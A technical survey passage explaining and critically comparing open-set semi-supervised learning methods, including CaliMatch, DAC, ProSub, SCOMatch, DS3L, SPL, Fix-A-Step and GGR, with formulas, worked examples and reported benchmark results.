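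OpenMatch also detected kinds of outliers that weren't in its unlabeled training data. Across four other data sets, the network trained on CIFAR-10 averaged an AUROC of 95.0%, compared with 91.6% for a network trained on all the animal labels but no outliers.

### Overconfidence and calibration

A cut-off of 0.5 makes sense only if the detector's probabilities mean what they appear to mean. *CaliMatch* measures this with the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into 15 bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are right:

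$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{15}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. On CIFAR-100, with 60% of the unlabeled pool from unseen classes, OpenMatch's classifier had an ECE of 0.256, meaning its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average. Its outlier detector had a higher ECE of 0.338. An overconfident classifier lets wrong pseudo-labels pass the 0.95 threshold, and an overconfident detector misclassifies both trucks and animals with high confidence.

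CaliMatch keeps OpenMatch's two heads and changes their training targets. Label smoothing, a common remedy for overconfidence, lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to something like 0.9 for every image. CaliMatch sets the amount of smoothing from held-out validation images and updates it every epoch. If the classifier gives a labeled cat a confidence of 0.97, but is right on only 80% of validation images in the same confidence bin, the target becomes 0.8 for cat and 0.04 for each of the other five animals. CaliMatch smooths the detector's targets the same way. Each head also divides its logits by a learned temperature, which starts at 1.5. Both the smoothing and the temperatures require labeled images beyond those used for training.

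To decide whether a pool image belongs to a seen class, CaliMatch combines the two heads' calibrated probabilities, p_k from the classifier and q_k from the detector:

$$s(u)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(u)\,q_k(u)$$

If the classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.6 for horse and 0.4 for deer, and the detectors for those classes output 0.7 and 0.6, the combined score s is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.66. OpenMatch would use only the horse output. An image enters training if s exceeds 0.5 and the largest class probability p_k exceeds 0.95. The second condition makes the combined score almost redundant for training, because when one class has at least 0.95 of the probability, s can't differ from that class's detector output q_k by more than 0.05. Any large gain over OpenMatch therefore has to come from the calibrated training.

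The ablation in *CaliMatch*, run with 60% of the pool unseen, shows how much each calibration adds to accuracy on the seen classes.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 85.8% | 77.0% | 60.2% | 39.7% |
| FixMatch | 94.2% | 85.5% | 64.7% | 42.9% |
| OpenMatch | 95.7% | 86.2% | 65.7% | 44.0% |
| Only the detector calibrated | 96.1% | 86.5% | 66.2% | 43.7% |
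| Only the classifier calibrated | 96.2% | 87.6% | 67.0% | 44.7% |
| Both calibrated (CaliMatch) | 96.6% | 87.6% | 68.6% | 44.7% |

Calibrating the classifier helped more than calibrating the detector on every data set. The improvement therefore comes partly from reducing ordinary pseudo-label errors, not only from handling unseen classes better. On full ImageNet, CaliMatch reached 63.0%, 1.2 points above OpenMatch and 6.3 above the supervised baseline.

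Calibration made the detector's probabilities more accurate but didn't make it much better at telling the two groups apart. On CIFAR-100, its ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.114, while its F1 score, which combines the share of outliers found with the share of flagged samples that were outliers, went from 0.696 to 0.687. Dividing a yes/no logit by a positive temperature can move the probability closer to 0.5 but never across it, so the temperature alone can't change any decision at that cut-off.

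Better probabilities make it more useful to adjust the cut-off. On CIFAR-10, CaliMatch was more accurate than OpenMatch at every cut-off tested from 0.5 to 0.8. Its accuracy rose as the cut-off increased to 0.7, then dipped because a stricter cut-off also rejects good images. OpenMatch gained little from stricter cut-offs, as expected if its mistakes have scores near 0 or 1, which are too extreme for a moderate cut-off to correct.

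Even a well-calibrated probability mixes two kinds of doubt. The network may be unsure because an image looks like both a cat and a dog, or because it looks like nothing the network has learned. Yu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *ANEDL*, replace the yes/no detector with a head that outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each class. The uncertainty is

$$u=\frac{K}{\sum_{k}(e_k+1)}$$

With six classes, an ambiguous image with evidence 27 for cat and 27 for dog has uncertainty u = 6/60 = 0.1, although the probability of each is 0.47. An image of a truck with no evidence for any class has u = 1. The classifier is still an ordinary softmax head, because evidential training alone gave worse classification.

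### Disagreement among several heads

All of these detectors learn what a seen class looks like mainly from the labels, so with five or ten labels per class they may treat almost everything as unfamiliar and reject most of the pool. Kong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diversify and Conquer*, call this over-rejection and look for a signal in the unlabeled data instead. They trained several semi-supervised models with the same labels and starting weights but different subsets of the pool, each half outliers. The models mostly agreed on seen-class images and disagreed on outliers, because the labels teach them to recognize a seen class such as cats, but whether they classify a truck as a horse or a frog depends on chance differences in training.

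Their method, DAC, gets this disagreement from one network with ten extra heads. Each head trains on the labels and on its own pseudo-labels. An additional loss reduces the mutual information between every pair of heads, which means that knowing one head's prediction should reveal as little as possible about the other's. The consensus score of an image averages over all pairs of heads:

$$\hat s(u)=\text{average over pairs }(i,j)\text{ of }\;\exp\!\big(-\lVert p_i(u)-p_j(u)\rVert_1\big)$$

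If two heads both assign 0.9 to horse and 0.02 to each of the other animals, the pair contributes 1. If one head instead assigns 0.9 to frog and 0.02 to horse, the distance between their predictions is 1.76 and the pair contributes 0.17. UASD also uses disagreement, but between epochs of a single network, whereas DAC trains its heads to differ.

DAC rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 across the pool, smooths them over time and uses Otsu's method to set a cut-off τ. An image whose score s is above τ has full weight, and one below it has weight (s/τ)^1.5, so an image scoring half the cut-off still has weight 0.35. The soft weight should limit the damage when Otsu's method misplaces the cut-off.

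Kong and colleagues compared versions of DAC on CIFAR-100, with 50 seen classes and 10 labels per class, and on ImageNet-30, with 1% of the seen-class images labeled.

| Version | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 59.8% | 72.7% |
| Ten heads, no push to differ | 60.4% | 74.1% |
| Heads trained to differ | 61.3% | 75.3% |
| The same, with soft weights | 63.9% | 78.7% |
| The same, with distillation instead | 64.2% | 82.3% |
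| Full DAC | 65.4% | 84.4% |

Detecting outliers by disagreement and dropping them added only 1.5 and 2.6 points. Most of the gain came from how the method used the score. "Distillation" here means teaching the shared features to reflect the consensus. The disagreement loss updates only the heads, since it would otherwise make the features worse for classifying animals. DAC treats all outliers as one extra class. For example, a truck with a consensus of 0.2 and a score of 0.9 for horse gets a target of 0.18 for horse and 0.8 for "unseen". Because a single target is unreliable, the loss compares it with a weighted average of other images' stored targets, with more weight on images that have similar features. This amounts to smoothing the scores over a graph that links similar images.

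Kong's group had already used a graph in UAGreg, described in *Unknown-Aware Graph Regularization for Robust Semi-Supervised Learning from Uncurated Data* (2024). In detectors that work from uncertainty, the losses for seen-class and unseen-class images conflict, and all unseen classes train under the same rule even though they may have little in common. UAGreg adds graph regularization to address both faults. In the DAC experiments, it reached 64.5% on the CIFAR-100 test and 82.1% on ImageNet-30, well ahead of FixMatch. On CIFAR-10 with five labels per class, it reached 79.6%, below FixMatch at 85.6% and DAC at 89.7%.

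DAC has drawbacks too. Kong and colleagues found it sensitive to the weight of the mutual-information loss, which pushes the heads apart on animals as well as trucks, especially when there are few classes. Memory use grows with the number of heads times the number of classes, and accuracy stops improving after a certain number of heads.

### The angle to the seen-class subspace

One can also skip the classifier's outputs and look at the features directly. Wallin and Svensson, who also worked on SeFOSS, took this route in *ProSub* (Wallin, Svensson and colleagues, 2024). Their starting point is an observation about fully trained networks, in which the features of labeled images gather tightly around one average vector per class. These averages span a subspace, and ProSub scores an image by the cosine of the angle between its features z and that subspace:

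$$s(z)=\frac{\lVert QQ^{\top}z\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, so QQᵀz is the part of z that lies inside it. Suppose features have three dimensions and the averages for cat and dog point along the first two axes. An image with features (3, 4, 0) lies between cat and dog and scores 1. An image with features (3, 0, 4) scores 0.6. Filtering by this score can therefore keep a seen-class image whose exact class is unclear, which a confidence threshold would drop.

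ProSub then turns the score into a probability that the image belongs to a seen class. It models the scores of seen-class and unseen-class images as two Beta distributions, flexible curves on the interval from 0 to 1, and applies Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{seen}\mid s)=\frac{\pi\,p_{\text{seen}}(s)}{\pi\,p_{\text{seen}}(s)+(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{unseen}}(s)}$$

Here π is the seen-class share of the pool. If a score is four times as common among seen-class images as among unseen-class ones, an image with that score has a 0.8 probability of being seen-class when π is 0.5, but 0.31 when π is 0.1. Unlike a fixed cut-off, the filter therefore accounts for contamination.

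It is unknown which pool images belong to which curve, so ProSub updates its estimates of the curves in every batch. It uses the current curves to compute each pool image's probability of being seen-class, then uses those probabilities as weights to compute a new mean and variance for each group. A simple formula converts these into the new curves. Labeled images count toward the seen-class group with full weight. ProSub then randomly keeps each pool image with its estimated probability of being seen-class, and trains kept images toward the subspace and the others away from it. A kept image gets a pseudo-label only if its prediction also has high confidence.

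Wallin and colleagues report accuracy on the seen classes and AUROC together.

| Seen classes (labels) | Unseen classes | FixMatch | SeFOSS | ProSub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (1,000) | CIFAR-100 | 92.7%, 0.66 | 91.5%, 0.90 | 92.8%, 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 (2,500) | CIFAR-10 | 72.0%, 0.46 | 68.5%, 0.79 | 74.2%, 0.97 |
| 20 of ImageNet-30 (2,600) | the other 10 | 94.1%, 0.52 | 92.5%, 0.97 | 93.4%, 0.98 |
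| 50 ImageNet classes (5,000) | 50 others | 69.8%, 0.48 | 69.2%, 0.80 | 71.2%, 0.96 |

ProSub's AUROC was far higher than FixMatch's, but its accuracy differed by about 2 points at most and was lower in one case. Wallin and colleagues also set π to the pool's true proportion, which a real user wouldn't know, though they report that the choice of π isn't critical.

How well the angle detects unseen classes depends heavily on how the features were trained. With CIFAR-100 as the seen classes, its AUROC after the first phase of training was 0.92, against 0.65 for energy on the same network. On a network trained with all the labels and no unlabeled data, energy did better, with 0.81 against 0.73 for the angle. Wallin and colleagues attribute the difference to ProSub's self-supervised loss, which also uses angles. With 10,000 labels, that loss alone raised accuracy from 70.2% to 78.3%, and adding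 the subspace loss raised it another 1.2 points.

Replacing the estimated probabilities with Otsu's cut-off lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.8% and AUROC from 0.97 to 0.67. Early in training, the scores of seen-class and unseen-class samples overlapped, so the cut-off was too low and let in many outliers. Otsu's method favors even splits, but this did not cause the drop because half the pool came from unseen classes.

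### A queue of likely outliers

In *SCOMatch*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue that detectors trained on labeled images rely too heavily on those few images. If the labeled cats all happen to be indoors, the detector may classify a cat on grass as an outlier, and further training on its own decisions won't correct the error. They therefore give the unseen classes their own labeled set and treat "unseen" as class K+1 of an ordinary semi-supervised problem.

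At each step, SCOMatch takes the unlabeled image in the batch whose highest predicted probability across the K seen classes is lowest, and adds it to a queue of supposed outliers. The queue holds eight images per seen class and drops the oldest to make room for a new one. With six seen classes, it holds 48 images, so a seen-class image added by mistake leaves after 48 steps. The network trains on random images from the queue as examples of class K+1, alongside the labeled images. Wang and colleagues found that the queue contained many seen-class images at first but improved quickly.

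With 25 labels per class and CIFAR-10's animals as the seen classes, SCOMatch reached 94.1% accuracy and an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 91.9% and 37.4% for FixMatch. On CIFAR-100 with 55 seen classes, SCOMatch's accuracy was 71.1% and FixMatch's was 69.9%. The largest gain was on TinyImageNet when 30% of the unlabeled data came from unseen classes. SCOMatch reached 54.2% accuracy there, compared with 40.8% for the best earlier method, but it scored below FixMatch on the same data set in the tests reported in *CaliMatch*.

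SCOMatch uses one head for both classification and detection instead of a separate detector. Wang and colleagues also tried a version with two heads, one for the K seen classes and one for K+1 classes, where the extra class is for outliers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 90.5%, below FixMatch's 91.7%, and AUROC fell from 99.3% to 61.4%. They think the two heads pulled the shared features in different directions, and that the K-class head overfitted because it was trained only on real labels. OpenMatch's two heads also share features, so the same conflict could arise there, but its detector learns a separate yes/no boundary around each class and doesn't have to gather all outliers into one cluster.

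## Weighting samples by their effect on the labeled loss

The filters described so far look for signs that an image belongs to an unseen class. Another approach is to measure how training on an unlabeled image affects the network's performance on labeled ones. If a training step on an image of a truck makes the network worse at classifying labeled animals, that image gets less weight. This approach doesn't require identifying which images belong to unseen classes.

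### DS3L and its two nested problems

Guo and colleagues proposed DS3L (Deep Safe Semi-Supervised Learning) in *Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data*. The method adds a weight function w(u; α), a small network with its own parameters α that takes an unlabeled image u and outputs its weight.

Finding good values for α is a bi-level optimization problem, which means that one optimization problem contains another. The inner problem trains the classifier while the weight function stays fixed:

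$$\hat\theta(\alpha)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{(x,y)}\ell(x,y;\theta)+\sum_{u}w(u;\alpha)\,\Omega(u;\theta)$$

Here ℓ is the loss on a labeled image and Ω is the loss of any semi-supervised method on an unlabeled one. The outer problem looks for the weight function whose classifier has the lowest labeled loss:

$$\hat\alpha=\arg\min_{\alpha}\;\sum_{(x,y)}\ell\big(x,y;\hat\theta(\alpha)\big)$$

Ideally, the outer problem would minimize the expected loss on new images, but that loss can't be computed, so it minimizes the loss on the labeled training set instead.

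An exact solution would require training a classifier to the end for every candidate α. DS3L takes one small step on each problem in turn:

1. Draw a batch of labeled images and a batch of unlabeled ones.
2. Update the classifier by one gradient step on the weighted loss, using the current α.
3. Compute the labeled loss of the updated classifier.
4. Work out how that loss would have changed with slightly different weights, and move α in the direction that lowers it.

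Step 4 works because the updated classifier is an explicit function of the weights used in step 2, so standard deep-learning software can differentiate through the update. This requires an extra forward and backward pass through both the classifier and the weight function. Guo and colleagues say training takes about three times as long as usual.

### Which samples gain weight

A short derivation shows what step 4 rewards. Let g_L be the gradient of the labeled loss, g_i the gradient of the loss on unlabeled image i, and w_i its weight. With step size η, step 2 moves the classifier to

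$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\Big(g_L+\sum_i w_i\,g_i\Big)$$

For small steps, raising w_i by one unit changes the labeled loss at θ′ by about −η g_L·g_i. Step 4 moves against this derivative, so if the weights were free numbers, each would change by

$$\Delta w_i\approx\eta_\alpha\,\eta\;\,g_L\cdot g_i$$

where η_α is the step size for the weights. An image therefore gains weight when its gradient points the same way as the labeled gradient and loses weight when it points the opposite way.

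Suppose the network has two parameters and the gradient of the labeled loss is (1, 0). Three unlabeled images each start with a weight of 0.5, and the product of the two step sizes is 0.1.

| Image's gradient | Product with (1, 0) | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| (−0.5, 0.6) | −0.5 | 0.45 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 |

The third gradient is orthogonal to the labeled one, so the image's weight doesn't change. If this image is a truck, DS3L doesn't remove it. The truck keeps half its influence and continues to change the second parameter, about which the labeled batch gives no information.

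DS3L computes every weight with one function, w(u_i; α), whose parameters α are shared across images. The update changes α by η_α η Σ_i (g_L·g_i) ∇_α w(u_i; α), so images that are similar under the weight function gain or lose weight together. The truck's weight could therefore still fall if it resembles images whose gradients oppose the labeled-loss gradient g_L, or rise if it resembles images whose gradients align with g_L.

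### DS3L's original results

Guo and colleagues tested DS3L on MNIST with six digits as the seen classes, ten labeled images per class and a pool of 30,000 unlabeled images. On CIFAR-10, they used the six animal classes as the seen classes, with 400 labeled images per class and a pool of 20,000 unlabeled images. For Ω, they used a simple consistency loss that compared each image with a noisy copy. They compared DS3L with pseudo-labeling, VAT, Mean Teacher and two other consistency methods.

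On both data sets, many of these methods fell below the supervised baseline once 40% of the pool came from unseen classes. DS3L stayed above it at 60%, and also when Guo and colleagues replaced the simple consistency loss with each of four established methods, including VAT and Mean Teacher. Since the pool's size was fixed, adding unseen-class images also removed seen-class ones. At 60%, the CIFAR-10 pool held only 8,000 seen-class images, which may explain some of the other methods' decline.

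The learned weights also separated seen-class images from unseen-class ones better than softmax probabilities did. The table gives 1 − AUROC, the chance that a random unseen-class image scores higher than a random seen-class one.

| Unseen share of the pool | MNIST, softmax | MNIST, DS3L | CIFAR-10, softmax | CIFAR-10, DS3L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.33% | 1.67% | 7.69% | 4.37% |
| 30% | 4.57% | 1.19% | 7.67% | 5.33% |
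| 60% | 7.32% | 3.57% | 15.03% | 10.47% |

AUROC doesn't depend on how common the unseen classes are, so a softmax network trained only on labeled data should score about the same in every row. But the comparison network's error on CIFAR-10 nearly doubles, so it was presumably trained on the unlabeled pool too, which would make it easier to beat than the supervised baseline.

Trucks can also keep their weight when the ranking is good. If training raises every animal's weight from 0.5 to 0.8 and leaves every truck's at 0.5, the AUROC is perfect, but each truck still contributes half of its loss. A hard filter would at least set some of the trucks' weights to zero.

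Later comparisons were less favorable to DS3L. On CIFAR-10, *Not All Parameters Should Be Treated Equally* (He, Han and colleagues) reports 78.1% accuracy for DS3L when 30% of the pool came from unseen classes and 76.9% when 60% did. The supervised baseline reached 76.3%, so DS3L was still safe, but by only 0.6 points at 60%. In *Fix-A-Step* (Huang, Sidhom and colleagues, 2022), with two animal and two vehicle classes in the pool, DS3L reached 74.7% and plain FixMatch reached 81.6%. Much of that gap probably reflects FixMatch's stronger training signal, since DS3L was paired with a simple consistency loss, but the result does show that weighting can't make up for a weak underlying method.

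### What the safety theorem guarantees

In the abstract, Guo and colleagues promise a result "never worse than learning from merely labeled data". The theorem behind this compares average losses on the n labeled training images:

$$\hat R(\hat\theta)\le\hat R(\theta_{\text{SL}}),\qquad \hat R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{(x,y)}\ell(x,y;\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{SL}}=\arg\min_\theta\hat R(\theta)$$

The supervised baseline θ_SL is by definition the network with the lowest possible labeled loss, so DS3L's network can't have a lower one. The inequality can hold only if the two losses are equal, which means only that DS3L fits the labeled images as well as possible.

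That guarantee is weak for a large network. On MNIST, the labeled set has only 60 images, which many different networks can fit almost perfectly. The theorem holds equally for one that gets 95% of new digits right and one that gets 60%. It would also hold for a network trained on thousands of wrong pseudo-labels, as long as the network still fitted the 60 labels. In a later overview, Li, a co-author of DS3L, describes the method as safe "in terms of empirical risk", meaning labeled loss, and says only that it is reasonable to expect better accuracy on new data.

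Weights change in proportion to g_L, which shrinks toward zero as the network fits its labels. After that, the labeled loss provides almost no information about which unlabeled images help, and the weights nearly stop changing. A truck image that still has a high weight at this point will probably keep it.

Guo and colleagues also state that the labeled loss falls at every step if the losses are smooth and their gradients are bounded, but these conditions aren't enough. If the labeled gradient is (1, 0) and an unlabeled batch with weight 1 has the gradient (−2, 0), their sum is (−1, 0). The classifier moves in the opposite direction to this sum, which raises the labeled loss. Step 4 would lower the batch's weight only after that move.

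A separate generalization theorem does concern new images. Let R be the expected loss on new data, α̂ the weight parameters that DS3L chooses and α* the best possible ones. The theorem appears in print with its two sides in an order that makes sense for a score to maximize. For a loss, the intended statement is presumably that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R\big(\hat\theta(\hat\alpha)\big)\le R\big(\hat\theta(\alpha^*)\big)+\frac{3\lambda+\sqrt{4d\ln n+8\ln(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}$$

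where d is the number of parameters in the weight function and λ limits how fast the loss can change with α. Guo and colleagues say that d is usually in the hundreds, whereas a deep classifier has millions of parameters. Choosing weights should therefore need far fewer labels than training the classifier itself.

This result comes closer to real safety. If the weight function can give every image zero weight, the supervised baseline is among the options α* must match or beat, so DS3L's expected loss could exceed the baseline's by at most the last term. But that term is large. With d = 100, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 1.2 for the 2,400 CIFAR-10 labels and 5.7 for the 60 MNIST labels, while guessing uniformly among six classes gives a loss of only about 1.8.

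The theorem also doesn't fully apply to DS3L. Bounds of this type assume that the labels test each candidate classifier fairly, but the inner problem has already trained every candidate on those same labels. Testing the candidates on held-out labels would close this gap.

### Held-out labels and a longer look ahead

Zhao and colleagues use held-out labels in this way to choose their cluster weights, and the method may not need many labels. On MNIST with outliers making up half the pool, accuracy was stable with as few as 25 validation images and stopped improving beyond 1,000.

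They also object that DS3L looks only one step ahead. An image can have no immediate effect on the labeled images and still harm them as training continues. To capture this, they differentiate the fully trained classifier with respect to the weights, a technique called implicit differentiation. If g_V is the gradient of the validation loss and H the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, then

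$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L_V}{\partial w_i}=-\,g_V^{\top}H^{-1}g_i,\qquad H^{-1}\approx\sum_{p=0}^{P}(I-H)^p$$

H is far too large to invert, so the formula uses the series instead. When P = 0, the series reduces to the identity matrix, and the formula becomes the one-step rule again.

Curvature can change the weight of the orthogonal image in the example. Suppose the validation gradient is also (1, 0), and let H have 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. For the gradient (0, 1), the derivative is now about +0.67 instead of 0, so the image loses weight. Training on it moves the second parameter, and the coupling then shifts the first in a direction that raises the validation loss. If the off-diagonal entries were −0.5, the image would gain weight instead.

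Looking more than one step ahead with implicit differentiation didn't consistently improve accuracy. In some MNIST tests with VAT, the one-step version of Zhao and colleagues' method was more accurate, and it takes less computation. Implicit differentiation was more robust when they reduced the number of validation images or removed other parts of the method.

Sharing weights within clusters may matter more. A single image's gradient is noisy, and averaging over a cluster reduces that noise. L2RW, an earlier method for wrongly labeled data from which DS3L takes its one-step scheme, gives every image its own weight. On CIFAR-10 with 75% outliers, the one-step version with clusters beat L2RW by 4.5 points. All methods in this test froze batch normalization, so weighted normalization probably doesn't explain the lead.

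### Safe Parameter Learning

An unseen-class image with any soft weight above zero still has some influence on the network. He and colleagues try to remove that influence afterwards. They assume that some of the network's parameters serve the seen classes while others have mainly fitted unseen-class data, and their method, Safe Parameter Learning (SPL), switches off the latter.

SPL starts from a network that an ordinary semi-supervised method has already trained. It keeps a share p of the parameters, namely those with the largest absolute values, and multiplies the rest by zero. The share is

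$$p=1-\delta\,(1-\tau)$$

where δ is now the unseen share of the pool and τ is the number of labeled images divided by the number of unlabeled ones. With 5,000 labels, 20,000 unlabeled images and 30% of the pool unseen, p is 1 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.775. A real user wouldn't know δ and would have to estimate it, for which He and colleagues suggest a technique for noisy labels.

A parameter's size only roughly indicates its usefulness, so SPL then improves the selection in two alternating stages. The first adjusts the mask, the list of which parameters are on, to lower the loss on 70% of a labeled validation set while keeping the parameters fixed. The second keeps the mask fixed and trains the remaining parameters on the labeled set and the pool. Each stage takes 300 iterations, which adds little to the training time.

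He et al. added SPL to six methods on CIFAR-10, with the animals as seen classes and 400 labels per seen class. One of the methods, curriculum labeling, trains a new network in each of several rounds, using more pseudo-labels each time. The supervised baseline reached 76.3% accuracy.

| Method | 30% unseen | 30% unseen, with SPL | 60% unseen | 60% unseen, with SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Π-Model | 75.7% | 78.6% | 74.5% | 77.2% |
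| Pseudo-labeling | 75.8% | 79.0% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| VAT | 76.9% | 80.1% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
| UASD | 77.6% | 78.2% | 76.0% | 76.8% |
| MTCF | 85.5% | 85.7% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Curriculum labeling | 83.2% | 87.8% | 82.1% | 84.1% |

With SPL, every method that had been below the baseline rose above it. SPL added almost nothing to MTCF, which has a trained outlier detector, but it helped curriculum labeling, the other strong method.

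The comparison isn't quite fair, because SPL learns from validation labels that the other methods used only for choosing settings. He et al. tested whether this matters by fine-tuning a curriculum-labeling network directly on those labels. On CIFAR-100, with 30% of the unlabeled pool from unseen classes, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 62.1%, while SPL raised it to 65.9%. But brief fine-tuning on a small set can easily overfit, so adding the validation images to the labeled set from the start would have been a more convincing test.

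In an ablation on CIFAR-10, most of SPL's gain over VAT came from using the validation labels to learn the mask. VAT alone had 76.9% accuracy. Selecting parameters by size, without the two later stages, gave 77.2%. Learning the mask on validation images, without retraining the parameters, gave 79.8%, and the full method gave 80.1%.

It is less clear that the masked parameters had stored unseen-class data. In a test with the Π-Model on CIFAR-100, accuracy changed little whether SPL kept 10% of the parameters or all of them. He and colleagues also found that SPL kept a smaller share of parameters near the output, and concluded that unseen classes mostly affect high-level features. But the later layers of such networks are wider, and wider layers usually have smaller individual weights, so selecting parameters by size would tend to remove more of them anyway.

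### Dropping opposed updates

DS3L calculates how each unlabeled image's gradient relates to the labeled gradient, but it uses the result only to adjust weights for later steps. One can also act on it immediately. Huang and colleagues do this for a whole batch at a time. If g_U is the gradient of the unlabeled loss over the batch, λ its weight and ε the step size, the network's parameters change to

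$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\begin{cases}\theta-\epsilon\,(g_L+\lambda g_U) & \text{if } g_L\cdot g_U>0\\[2pt] \theta-\epsilon\,g_L & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rule requires one extra inner product per step and no weight function, detector or cut-off. It doesn't permanently reject any image, since an image from a dropped batch can still contribute when it appears in another batch. Huang and colleagues' full method, Fix-A-Step, combines the rule with blending unlabeled images into the labeled ones. They also tested the full method on heart scans.

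They prove that every step goes in a direction that lowers the labeled loss of the current batch. For the first case, the product of the step direction with the labeled gradient is

$$-(g_L+\lambda g_U)\cdot g_L=-\lVert g_L\rVert^2-\lambda\,g_L\cdot g_U<0$$

and in the second case the step is an ordinary supervised one. This rules out the harmful step described above for DS3L. It is still a statement about one batch and a small enough step. A direction that helps 64 labeled images may not help the rest of the labeled set, let alone new images, and Huang and colleagues say that the rule doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

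The rule is also stricter than the proof requires. For example, with a labeled gradient of (1, 0), an unlabeled gradient of (−0.5, 0.6) and λ = 1, the rule drops the unlabeled part, even though following the sum, (0.5, 0.6), would still lower the labeled loss, only half as fast.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of the rule alone on CIFAR-10's six animal classes, with 400 labels per class. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

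| Method | No unseen classes in the pool | Half the classes unseen | Only unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Π-Model | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Mean Teacher | +1.0 | +1.8 | +0.6 |
| VAT | +0.3 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Pseudo-labeling | +0.9 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| FixMatch | −0.2 | +0.2 | +1.3 |

These figures come from a single split of the data, so any one cell is weak evidence. The average gain was about 0.9 points in both columns with unseen classes and 0.4 points without them, so some of the benefit seems to come from handling ordinary mistakes on seen-class images. The rule contributed less than the blending. With only unseen classes in the pool, blending alone raised FixMatch from 78.5% to 81.5%, and adding the rule raised it to 82.7%.

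### Geometric Gradient Rectification

Dropping the whole unlabeled gradient wastes the part of it that doesn't conflict with the labels. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, remove only the conflicting part. When g_U·g_L is negative, their method, GGR, replaces the unlabeled gradient with

$$\tilde g_U=g_U-\frac{g_U\cdot g_L}{\lVert g_L\rVert^2}\,g_L$$

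and otherwise leaves it as it is. This is a projection. Of all the vectors that don't oppose g_L, it picks the one closest to g_U.

For the labeled gradient (1, 0) and the unlabeled gradient (−0.5, 0.6), the dot product is −0.5, so the formula adds 0.5 × (1, 0) to the unlabeled gradient and gives (0, 0.6). The table shows what each method does with each of the three example images when that image is alone in its batch.

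| Image's gradient | DS3L | Fix-A-Step's rule | GGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.3) | Raises its weight | Uses it in full | Uses it in full |
| (−0.5, 0.6) | Lowers its weight | Drops it | Uses (0, 0.6) |
| (0, 1) | Leaves its weight alone | Drops it | Uses it in full |

Real batches contain many images, and both Fix-A-Step's rule and GGR use only their combined gradient. If the three images share a batch, their average gradient is (0.1, 0.63). This average doesn't oppose (1, 0) because a helpful image offsets the harmful second one, so both methods use all of it, including the second image's part.

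GGR alters only the unlabeled gradient, so it keeps the full labeled step. PCGrad, an older method for training a network on several tasks at once, would also remove part of the labeled gradient. When the two gradients nearly cancel out, PCGrad barely reduces the labeled loss.

### Hard samples oppose the labels more than outliers do

Chen and colleagues also measured which unlabeled images conflict with the labels by computing the cosine of the angle between each image's gradient and an ideal supervised direction. A cosine of 1 means the two have the same direction, 0 means they are orthogonal, and −1 means they are opposite. Most unseen-class images had gradients nearly orthogonal to the supervised direction. The gradients that opposed it most strongly came from hard seen-class samples with wrong targets.

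The last layer suggests why. For a pseudo-labeled image, the gradient of that layer's weights is the error vector e, the predicted probabilities minus the target, multiplied by the features f. The product of two images' gradients therefore splits into two factors:

$$g_i\cdot g_j=(e_i\cdot e_j)\,(f_i\cdot f_j)$$

The first factor compares the two samples' errors, and the second compares their image features. Suppose there are only two seen classes and the labeled batch has one deer and one horse, each with a probability of 0.6 for its true class. An unlabeled image has the pseudo-label "horse" and a horse probability of 0.7. Its error product is −0.24 with the labeled deer and +0.24 with the labeled horse. Because these products are equal in size, the total is positive if the image's features are more similar to the labeled horse's and negative if they are more similar to the labeled deer's.

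| Image with pseudo-label "horse" | Feature product with the deer | Feature product with the horse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A horse | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.096 |
| A deer | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.096 |
| A truck unlike both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A truck somewhat like a horse | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.072 |

The feature products are made up, but the pattern holds generally for this layer. A mislabeled deer looks like the labeled deer and pushes the network toward the opposite answer. A truck that resembles neither animal has no consistent effect on the two labels. If a truck looks somewhat like a horse, its gradient aligns with the labeled gradient, so DS3L would raise its weight and neither Fix-A-Step's rule nor GGR would interfere.

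These gradient rules therefore mostly protect against wrong pseudo-labels on seen-class images, and only secondarily filter outliers. That may be useful, since a conventional filter would often discard the hard deer. But an orthogonal gradient isn't necessarily harmless. In a network with millions of parameters, almost any two unrelated gradients are nearly orthogonal, and Chen and colleagues describe large numbers of outliers as noise that weakens the learning signal.

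The noise also limits GGR's guarantee that a small enough step lowers the labeled loss, at least for the parameters to which GGR applies. The allowed step size is proportional to v·g_L/‖v‖², where v is the combined update and g_L is the labeled gradient. For a labeled gradient of (1, 0) alone, this ratio is 1. Adding an orthogonal truck gradient of (0, 3) reduces it to 0.1, so the step size would have to be a tenth as large to guarantee a lower labeled loss.

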